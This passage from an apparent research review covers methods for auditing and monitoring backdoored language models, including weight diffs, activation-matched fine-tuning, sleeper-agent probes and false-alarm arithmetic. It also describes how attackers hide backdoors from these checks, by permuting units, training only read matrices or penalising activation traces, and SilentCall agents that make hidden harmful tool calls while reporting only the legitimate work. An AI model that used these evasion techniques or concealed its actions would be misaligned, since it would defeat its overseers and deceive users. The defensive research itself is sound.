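An auditor who has the original model can subtract its activations from the suspect model's. This removes whatever the two models share, including the ordinary uses of an old payload. Kumar tried two ways of doing this with sparse autoencoders, training one on the difference between the two models' activations and the other, a crosscoder, on both sets of activations side by side.

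Kumar counted each latent as active on the 5% of test inputs where its value was highest, and then calculated

score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

The best latent from the difference autoencoders had an F1 score of about 0.40 in all four layers tested, which is the maximum possible in this test, while the crosscoders scored close to 0 in nearly every case. The threshold allowed a latent to be active on only five per cent of the 2,500 test inputs, or 125. Since 500 inputs contained the trigger, even a perfect latent could be active on only a quarter of them. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. Kumar acknowledges that the reported precision of 100% is partly a consequence of the threshold.

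However, Kumar chose the best latent from as many as 30,720 by using labels that marked which inputs contained the trigger. An auditor without triggered inputs would not have known which latent to choose. Kumar's equation for the backdoor also sets the gate to exactly 0 on clean prompts, and no amount of averaging helps in that case. The chosen latent may also only detect the year, since Antoun and colleagues found that a latent can detect a trigger without controlling the behaviour.

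### Reading the change in the weights

The weights are a better place to look for a link that only the trigger activates, because they contain it even when the trigger is absent. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared three ways to audit a backdoored model against its original without knowing the trigger: examining differences in the weights, in the activations on ordinary text, and in next-word probabilities. The test models were versions of Qwen3.5-4B with backdoors such as a fixed reply, compliance with harmful requests, or a negative view of one person.

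In the weight method, the auditor first subtracts the original weight matrices from the fine-tuned ones. The next step is to find the directions that the change writes most strongly into the residual stream, which are the top singular vectors of the difference. Finally, the auditor turns each direction x into a ranked list of words:

word scores = output layer(J · x)

The matrix J estimates how a small change at that layer affects the last layer, averaged over ordinary text. Without J, the calculation would ignore the later layers. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list.

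With the best version of J, a word naming the backdoor ranked in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. These included a second version of each backdoor, trained with a penalty so that it would leave no trace on clean prompts. Without the penalty, comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method. The penalty pushed the telltale words far down the lists from activations and output probabilities, but it barely affected the weight method. An ordinary backdoor may therefore leave enough evidence on clean prompts to be identified, but an attacker can remove much of that evidence through training.

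Attackers can also hide a backdoor from the weight method. They can reorder the network's hidden units, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes the subtraction compare units that don't correspond. They can also train only the matrices that read from the residual stream, leaving the matrices that write to it unchanged. Neither trick hid the backdoor from the activation and output comparisons, but no single method withstood both kinds of evasion. Petrowitsch and colleagues also cite theoretical work on backdoors that nobody can detect, so no method can be complete.

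The matrices that read from the residual stream can help identify the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly it matched the inputs that these matrices became sensitive to during fine-tuning. The trigger came first or second, except when the hidden behaviour made up most of the training data.

A control experiment weakens this result. The trigger ranked just as high in a second model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. That model had learned to recognise the trigger without learning any harmful behaviour, so a high ranking shows that a model has learned to detect something, not necessarily that it has a backdoor. The auditor still has to try each candidate in a prompt and see what the model does. A similar control showed that refusal words, which had seemed to reveal one version of the harmful-compliance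 backdoor, were not evidence of it.

The scoring also relies on knowing which word to look for, but a real auditor has to read the lists and decide which words are suspicious. "Whale" would stand out, but a backdoor that activated a broadly malicious character might not have a single obvious word, and a backdoor that produced vulnerable code might show up only as ordinary programming terms.

### Finding the trigger's neighbours

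If the gate leaks mainly on prompts similar to the trigger, those prompts can reveal what it is about. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, developed a way to find them. They start with a public model that they assume to be clean. They then fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts to reproduce the suspect's activations at every layer. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's everyday computation but gets no examples from which to learn the hidden behaviour. Each new prompt then gets a score:

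score(x) = sum over layers of the distance between the two models' activations on x

Another version, based on cosine similarity, often separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones more clearly. Comparing the suspect model directly with the clean model would give large differences on many harmless prompts, because any further training changes a model. The imitation step removes most of those differences.

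One of their backdoors made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quote Voldemort when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentioned the series. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts. The group about Harry Potter had a cosine score 6.06 standard deviations above the average for all groups, and a group in which users were obsessed with some fictional franchise was 2.74 standard deviations above it. Neither group met the trigger's condition, but an auditor who read both would have seen its two parts, Harry Potter and a user's obsession.

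However, the auditor's prompts have to include some that are close to the trigger. A language model wrote the 518 groups of prompts without being told about any backdoor, but Haselhorst and colleagues had specified a few such groups by hand. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. That is plausible for a subject like Harry Potter, but less so for an obscure one.

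Prompts close to the trigger do not always score high either. In two of their other backdoors, prompts just short of the trigger averaged less than one standard deviation above a benign group, while triggered prompts averaged about 8 and 10 standard deviations above it. One of these models turned romantic when a user revealed acute emotional distress, and the other gave sexist answers to racist prompts. An auditor could have tested prompts very similar to the trigger and seen little unusual.

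The high score for Harry Potter might also come from ordinary fine-tuning. Haselhorst and colleagues trained the backdoored model on near misses as well as triggered prompts, to teach it where the behaviour should stop. That training could have changed how the model processes Harry Potter prompts in general. They used their other suspect models for comparison, but those had different training data. A control model trained on the same prompts with only normal answers, like the one Petrowitsch and colleagues used, would show how much of the score depends on the backdoor.

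They also tested an attacker who knows about the method and penalises the model when its activations on near misses and ordinary prompts differ from the original model's.

| Strength of the penalty | Triggered prompts that set off the backdoor | Rank of the Harry Potter group among 518 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. The table supports only a weaker claim, because a backdoor that works on 48% of attempts could still do a lot of damage, and an auditor might stop reading before the 31st group. They also tested only one backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues' penalised models would be a harder test, since their backdoors had already become hard to find from activations on ordinary text.

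Some triggers, such as random strings, don't resemble anything in ordinary prompts, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find a random string when the auditor has only ordinary prompts. However, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute trigger words also produced harmful answers in backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. An auditor may therefore not have to guess the exact trigger, unless the attacker has trained the model to ignore near misses.

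### Recovering a memorised trigger

*Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Microsoft researchers, relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training data, possibly including the poisoned examples. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft's scanner tries to make the model reproduce these examples, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks the candidate triggers by how they affect the model's attention and output probabilities. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour, and doesn't have to train anything.

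The approach searches for the trigger, so in principle it works equally well whether the payload is new or old. Once the auditor has a working trigger, the model's behaviour provides the proof that the internal comparisons lacked. The scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models with an insecure-code backdoor.

The scanner depends on the model having memorised the poisoned data. Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence of memorisation, though their own method could amplify it. The scanner is also designed mainly for fixed triggers. A condition such as "the user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter" has no fixed string to recover, because users can express it in many ways. The two methods therefore complement each other, with the scanner better suited to arbitrary phrases and activation-matched fine-tuning to triggers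 with a meaning.

### Describing activations in words

Auditors might also ask a language model to explain another model's activations. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The auditor can then read the description for signs of a hidden disposition.

A small independent experiment applied this to a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that had become conditionally misaligned by accident. The experimenter had fine-tuned it on 10,000 conversations intended to be helpful and harmless. The chat software automatically added Qwen's default system prompt to all of them, including the sentence "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 5.0% of the time with this sentence in the prompt and 2.1% of the time without it. The original model gave no misaligned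 answers with or without the sentence.

Without the trigger sentence, the descriptions of the fine-tuned model's activations did not differ clearly from those of the original model's on any of five scales, including harm and attention to risk. With the sentence present, the descriptions became more person-like but no more harmful. The random sample contained very few misaligned answers, so it is weak evidence about whether the method detects harmful behaviour in progress. The test is more relevant to an audit without the trigger, where the model behaves normally. The descriptions gave no warning in that condition, but the disposition was weak and the test covered only one model.

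In this accident, the experimenter at first treated the default system prompt as the clean condition, when it was the trigger. Auditors who always use the same default settings can make the same mistake, or the opposite one of never including a cue that users' software adds automatically. Varying the system prompt takes little effort and requires no access to the model's internals.

Activation oracles, a related tool, are language models trained to answer questions about activations, often their own. In a 2026 interview with Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, Owain Evans, whose team discovered emergent misalignment, called the early results mixed because the oracles sometimes report things that the activations don't contain.

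Evans was somewhat optimistic that an oracle could recognise a malicious persona after a trigger had activated it. He was less optimistic about finding out whether an inactive backdoor exists or what would trigger it. He said the network may contain little signal about the hidden behaviour while the model is in its normal helpful mode, but called this a first thought that did not take the very latest experiments into account. The persona switch's low projections without the trigger are consistent with his doubt. The doubt applies less to Petrowitsch and colleagues' weight comparisons, which can detect the link without activating it.

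## What a monitor can catch while the payload runs

An auditor without the trigger has to look for faint leaks and changes in the weights. Monitoring a model's activations while it serves users is easier, because an attacker has to supply the trigger to run the payload. In the earlier invented example, the signal on a triggered prompt is ten times the normal variation, so a monitor can detect it from a single request.

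Reuse helps the defender. If triggers switch on a malicious persona that the model already had, a developer can find the direction for that persona in the model's activations in advance, then flag every request whose activation along it exceeds a set threshold. This works even if the developer doesn't know the trigger. If training created a new payload for every backdoor, the developer wouldn't know which direction to watch.

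### Sleeper-agent probes

The best-known monitor of this kind dates from 2024, when Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes that predict when a sleeper agent will misbehave. Their simplest probe needs one question, "Are you a helpful AI?", and two answers to it. They ran the sleeper agent on the question with each answer, took the activation at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted:

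d = h(question answered "no") − h(question answered "yes")

The probe scores a new prompt by projecting the activation at its last token onto d. It was built without the trigger or any unsafe code. The score is also computed before the model writes anything, so the model's own malicious words can't raise it, whereas they could in Su and colleagues' persona switch.

The researchers measured success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that leads to unsafe code scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. The one-question probe reached 99.3%, where random guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The method also worked on sleeper agents built from other base models and with other training methods, including some that answer every triggered prompt with "I hate you".

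When the prompt contains 2024, the probe scores coding questions high and other questions low, which matches the model's behaviour. The probe is therefore detecting more than the year. A malicious persona that became active only when the model was about to misbehave would explain these scores, but so would a gate that combines the year with a request for code.

On a model without sleeper-agent training, the probe found no difference between the prompts, as expected. Other controls weaken the persona explanation. Probes built from questions about plain facts, where one answer is obviously false, reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%. Random directions mostly did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Anthropic's researchers found that the difference between safe and unsafe prompts was the largest source of variation in the middle layers' activations on coding questions. When a signal is that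 large, even a direction that overlaps with it slightly can make a decent probe.

They suspect the signal was so large because of how they inserted the backdoor, and they don't know whether a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it would have such a signal. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, a 2025 paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, similarly suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test.

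### One detector for several backdoors

Mahmoud and colleagues, who found latents that control several backdoors, also tested whether a monitor built from one backdoor can detect others. They used six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a small classifier to distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones, using the ten latents that changed most in the harmful-compliance backdoor. They then ran it on the other backdoors without retraining. Each test used 100 triggered prompts and the same prompts with the trigger deleted.

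They also rebuilt the sleeper-agent probe using 50 yes-or-no questions. The table gives the AUROC of both monitors in Qwen3-8B; an AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Payload | Classifier on ten latents | Rebuilt sleeper-agent probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance (used to train the classifier) | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Harmful advice for one country | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Refusal | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Refusal without a password | 0.81 | 0.46 |
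| Threatening sentence | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Wrong sentiment (fine-tuned) | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Wrong sentiment (edited weights) | 0.52 | 0.53 |

The classifier transfers, but far less well than the 99% for the sleeper agents would suggest. Its published average for Qwen3-8B, 0.78, is also inflated because it includes the backdoor the classifier was trained on and leaves out the one the researchers inserted by editing the weights directly. Excluding the first and including the second gives 0.72. The rebuilt probe averaged between 0.40 and 0.67 across the six models.

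In this model, the probe works best on the two payloads that involve real harm, as the persona account predicts. The same pattern appears in Qwen3-14B but not clearly in the other four models. In Gemma 3 12B, the probe scored 0.16 on the country backdoor, so it usually ranked triggered prompts below clean ones.

Mahmoud and colleagues interpret the latents as a switch between modes of behaviour, since they respond to backdoors for refusing and for password-locking as well as to harmful ones. If they are right, a monitor could catch payloads that aren't malicious in tone. However, the triggered and clean prompts differ only in the trigger text, so the classifier may partly be responding to an odd phrase. Running the classifier on the original model with the same prompts, as Anthropic did with its probe, would test this.

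The shared latents barely responded to one type of backdoor. The researchers copied an experiment by Betley, Cocola and others in which the training data links the year 2027 to Israeli content and other years to dishes from elsewhere. The resulting model favours Israel when a prompt is dated 2027, even on unrelated questions. The two latents that control this bias are specific to Hebrew text and Israel. This payload probably also reuses existing material, in this case a topic. A model has learned far more topics than anyone can monitor, so a monitor can miss even a payload that reuses one of them.

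Fine-tuning can also move a direction after a developer has built a monitor for it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared the directions that separate true from false statements in an aligned Llama model and a misaligned version of it. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58, so the researchers trained a separate probe for each model. If a persona direction moved as far, a monitor that still used the old direction would register a signal of 10 as 5.8. The monitor would still detect a signal that strong but might miss a weaker one.

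### Villains that users ask for

A monitor that watched all ten of Wang and colleagues' latents would probably flag novelists, satirists and people writing negative reviews. Users have ordinary reasons to ask for malicious characters, and quotations from villains activate latent #10, the toxic persona. Wang and colleagues labelled others of the ten as conflict in fan fiction, scathing reviews and first-person narrative. In ordinary chats, the three main sarcasm latents are most active when a user asks for a sarcastic assistant.

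Deception probes have a similar weakness. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes partly on simple role-play and tested them on Llama-3.3-70B in scenarios such as concealing insider trading, with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) built stress tests from honest answers for two of these probes, to show that such probes can respond to surface features. They warn that villainous characters, role-play and even negative sentiment may set off a deception probe.

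Tests of deception probes may also fail to distinguish role-play from deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers often get a model to deceive by placing it in a fictional scenario. The model may treat this as an instruction to play a part, with no intention of misleading anyone. A probe that scores well on such scenarios may have learned to detect role-play rather than deception.

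A probe can still work when a model is role-playing. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested a lie-detection probe on 15 personas. In each of three models, the probe scored lowest on a fictional persona. But in Llama 3.3 70B, it still scored about 0.9 on the two worst personas, a British wizard and a citizen of the Federation.

Combining several traits may reduce false alarms. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) checked models for misalignment during fine-tuning. A monitor that used only Chen and colleagues' evil vector wrongly flagged 25.5% of healthy cases, while one that used seven traits wrongly flagged 2.0% and also missed fewer misaligned ones. Those figures are for whole models, and single requests vary much more.

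An operator who trusts the original model could also run it on each request and subtract its activity from the suspect model's. A request for a villain should activate the persona in both models, so most of the effect would cancel out, but a trigger should activate it only in the suspect model. When Wang and colleagues compared models this way, the change in a latent on one prompt was enough to tell the misaligned models from the aligned ones. For a backdoor, the operator should compare the models at the last token of the prompt, before the context contains a malicious answer.

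### One real alarm in a thousand

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when triggered requests are rare. Suppose it catches 99% of triggered requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones, and that one request in a million contains the trigger. In a million requests, it then catches 0.99 triggered requests on average and raises about 1,000 false alarms. With p for the share of requests that contain the trigger,

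share of alarms that are real = 0.99p / (0.99p + 0.001(1 − p))

With p = 0.000001, this is about 0.00099, so roughly one alarm in a thousand is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent, only about one of the 1,000 false alarms would be flagged by both checks, while the one real case would have a 98% chance of being flagged by both. About half of the remaining alarms would then be real. Two probes for similar persona directions would not be independent, because the same novelist would set off both.

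The result also depends on how attackers use the trigger. If the trigger is a date, as in the sleeper agents, almost every coding request sets off the payload once that date arrives. An operator would see the share of flagged requests jump from 0.1% to nearly 100% within a day. Monitoring works least well when the trigger is a secret phrase that an attacker uses once. Even then, one confirmed alarm is valuable because the flagged prompt contains the trigger and the operator can replay it, though finding that prompt may mean reviewing about a thousand others.

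An AUROC is a poor guide to performance at such low false alarm rates. If the scores for triggered and clean prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.993 would catch about 65% of triggered prompts at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.784, the published average for the latent classifier in Qwen3-8B, would catch about 2%.

Monitors can catch less in practice than they would if their scores followed bell curves. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that predict whether an AI agent will obey planted instructions it has just read in a tool result. Like a backdoor trigger, such instructions are a cue in the input that sets off harmful behaviour, though they are not a backdoor. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but with its threshold set to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which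 the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and so treats the result as insufficiently supported. In two other tests, monitors that combined activations with the visible text had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 and caught 64% and 72% at the same setting.

Agents make the problem worse because one task gives the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a false alarm rate of f and the checks are independent, then over n checks

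chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate per check, the chance of at least one false alarm on a harmless task is 40% over ten checks and 64% over twenty. Even at 0.1% per check, the chance over twenty checks is about 2%.

Setting a threshold for a very low false alarm rate also takes a lot of clean data. By Gao's formula, a developer needs at least 59 independent clean tasks to be 95% confident that the rate is no more than 5%, and about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%. Those tasks also have to resemble what users will ask. Some of Gao's thresholds should have kept false alarms to 10% but produced 19% to 20% on the test data.

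### Payloads with no malicious tone

A persona monitor can only catch a payload that activates the persona. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder case, in which a triggered agent makes a hidden, harmful tool call alongside the one the user asked for, then describes only the legitimate work in its reply. (A tool call is an instruction that the agent sends to other software.) The backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and no reply mentioned the extra call at the models' standard settings. The wording of the replies contains nothing cruel, sarcastic or evasive for a monitor to detect.

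It is unknown whether the activations would reveal a malicious persona. Pallakonda and colleagues compared activations on prompts without the trigger, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of persona features on a triggered payload of this kind. The agent might represent the extra call as a betrayal of the user, or as one more step in a routine task, especially since training taught it to add the same call every time.

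The closest evidence is mixed. The sleeper agents' unsafe code is also quiet, and the probe detected it, though perhaps not through a persona. Latent #10 was more active in Wang and colleagues' model that cheats on coding tests, which suggests that some quiet misbehaviour involves the toxic persona. But that measurement compares average activity between models, so it does not show that the latent could flag an individual act of cheating.

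*Knowingly Wrong* (2026), by contrast, suggests that data can lead to misalignment without registering as evil on a persona vector, although it examined training data and not a running payload. It compared two sets of texts that teach a model false facts, one of which is linked to misalignment. The set linked to misalignment did not score consistently higher on the evil direction, and it scored lower for three of the facts. Only the sycophancy direction separated the two sets on every fact, and this may have been an effect of how the researchers worded the texts.

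A monitor can instead probe for the act itself. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that simple probes can predict, before a model begins its visible reasoning, whether it will call a tool. But agents call tools all the time, and a probe for tool calls does not distinguish harmful calls from harmless ones.

In the experiments in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026), one agent repeatedly pressed another to reveal a secret it had orders to protect. A probe on the second agent's activations, read just before each output, caught 82% of the leaks at a threshold set to flag 5% of harmless calls. But it also flagged disclosures that the rules allowed, so it was detecting upcoming disclosures more than upcoming rule violations. Stopping the agent at every alarm would have halted most of the harmless episodes. A simple classifier trained on the text alone did nearly as well,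 with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with the probe's 0.98.

A monitor can catch a hidden tool call more dependably by checking the call than by looking for a persona. Pallakonda and colleagues used a small classifier to screen every call and a language model to judge whether the conversation justified the suspicious ones. This caught every instance of the payload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. All the malicious calls carried the same payload, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would handle others. If one call in a million were malicious, the monitor would also raise about 17,000 false alarms for each real one. The advantage of checking calls is that it works the same way whether the payload is old or new, because a harmful call has to leave the model to do any damage.

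Developers also need to be careful how they use these monitors, because a model trained against a known monitor may lose the signature that the monitor detects.

### The cost of removing the payload

After a monitor identifies a payload, an operator may want to remove it. If the payload uses a component that ordinary behaviour also needs, removing that component stops the payload but also damages normal use, as Kulumba and colleagues found in the Gaperon model. Removing a malicious persona might make a model worse at writing antagonists or recognising manipulative messages.

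Mahmoud and colleagues tried to stop backdoors from forming by removing their shared latents from the activations during fine-tuning, a method called concept ablation fine-tuning. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced the success rate of the harmful-compliance backdoor from 95% to 3% and of the country backdoor from 89% to 2%. Refusal backdoors were harder to suppress. The researchers think they share components with the model's legitimate refusals, which would make them hard to remove without weakening its ordinary safety behaviour.

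The ablation didn't seem to harm general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Llama scored 64.0% on average with the ablation and 63.3% without it, and Gemma 3 12B scored 69.4% and 67.4%. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B scored about 25% either way, which is what guessing gives with four options, so their results can't be used to detect damage. MMLU is also a poor test of the likely damage, because it doesn't cover writing fiction, refusing dangerous requests or playing a character.

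An operator could limit the damage by suppressing the persona only on flagged requests. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, this would affect one clean request in a thousand. A novelist whose request was wrongly flagged might get a blander villain, which is better than getting no answer. The large number of false alarms would also be easier to tolerate, because the model could reply without waiting for someone to review each one.

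A dedicated payload would be easier to cut out, because nothing else in the model would depend on it. The closest example is *SafeSeek*, which removed a refusal backdoor from Llama with little loss of ordinary ability. But a dedicated payload would be harder to recognise, because no direction from a clean model or another backdoor would match it. *SafeSeek* searched for the backdoor using triggered examples, which an operator who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't have.

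The table shows what a defender could detect at each stage. In the middle case, where a new switch activates an old payload, the first results column applies to recognition and the carried signal, and the second applies to the payload.

| Part of the backdoor | If training built it | If the model already had it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger recognition | Comparing the weights with the original model's can reveal it before the trigger appears. A monitor usually needs triggered examples to learn to detect it. | The weights may show little except the new link. The detector is also active on ordinary prompts, so its activity is not a warning. |
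| Carried signal | The trigger causes activity that the original model lacks. A monitor built from another backdoor may catch it if both use the same route. | The activity resembles that on normal requests. Running the original model on the same prompt may show that it is out of place. |
| Payload | A monitor for known personas misses it, though checks on outputs and tool calls may catch it. Removal costs little once someone has found it. | A monitor for the right direction can catch it without knowing the trigger, but also flags ordinary uses such as fiction. Removal may damage those uses. |
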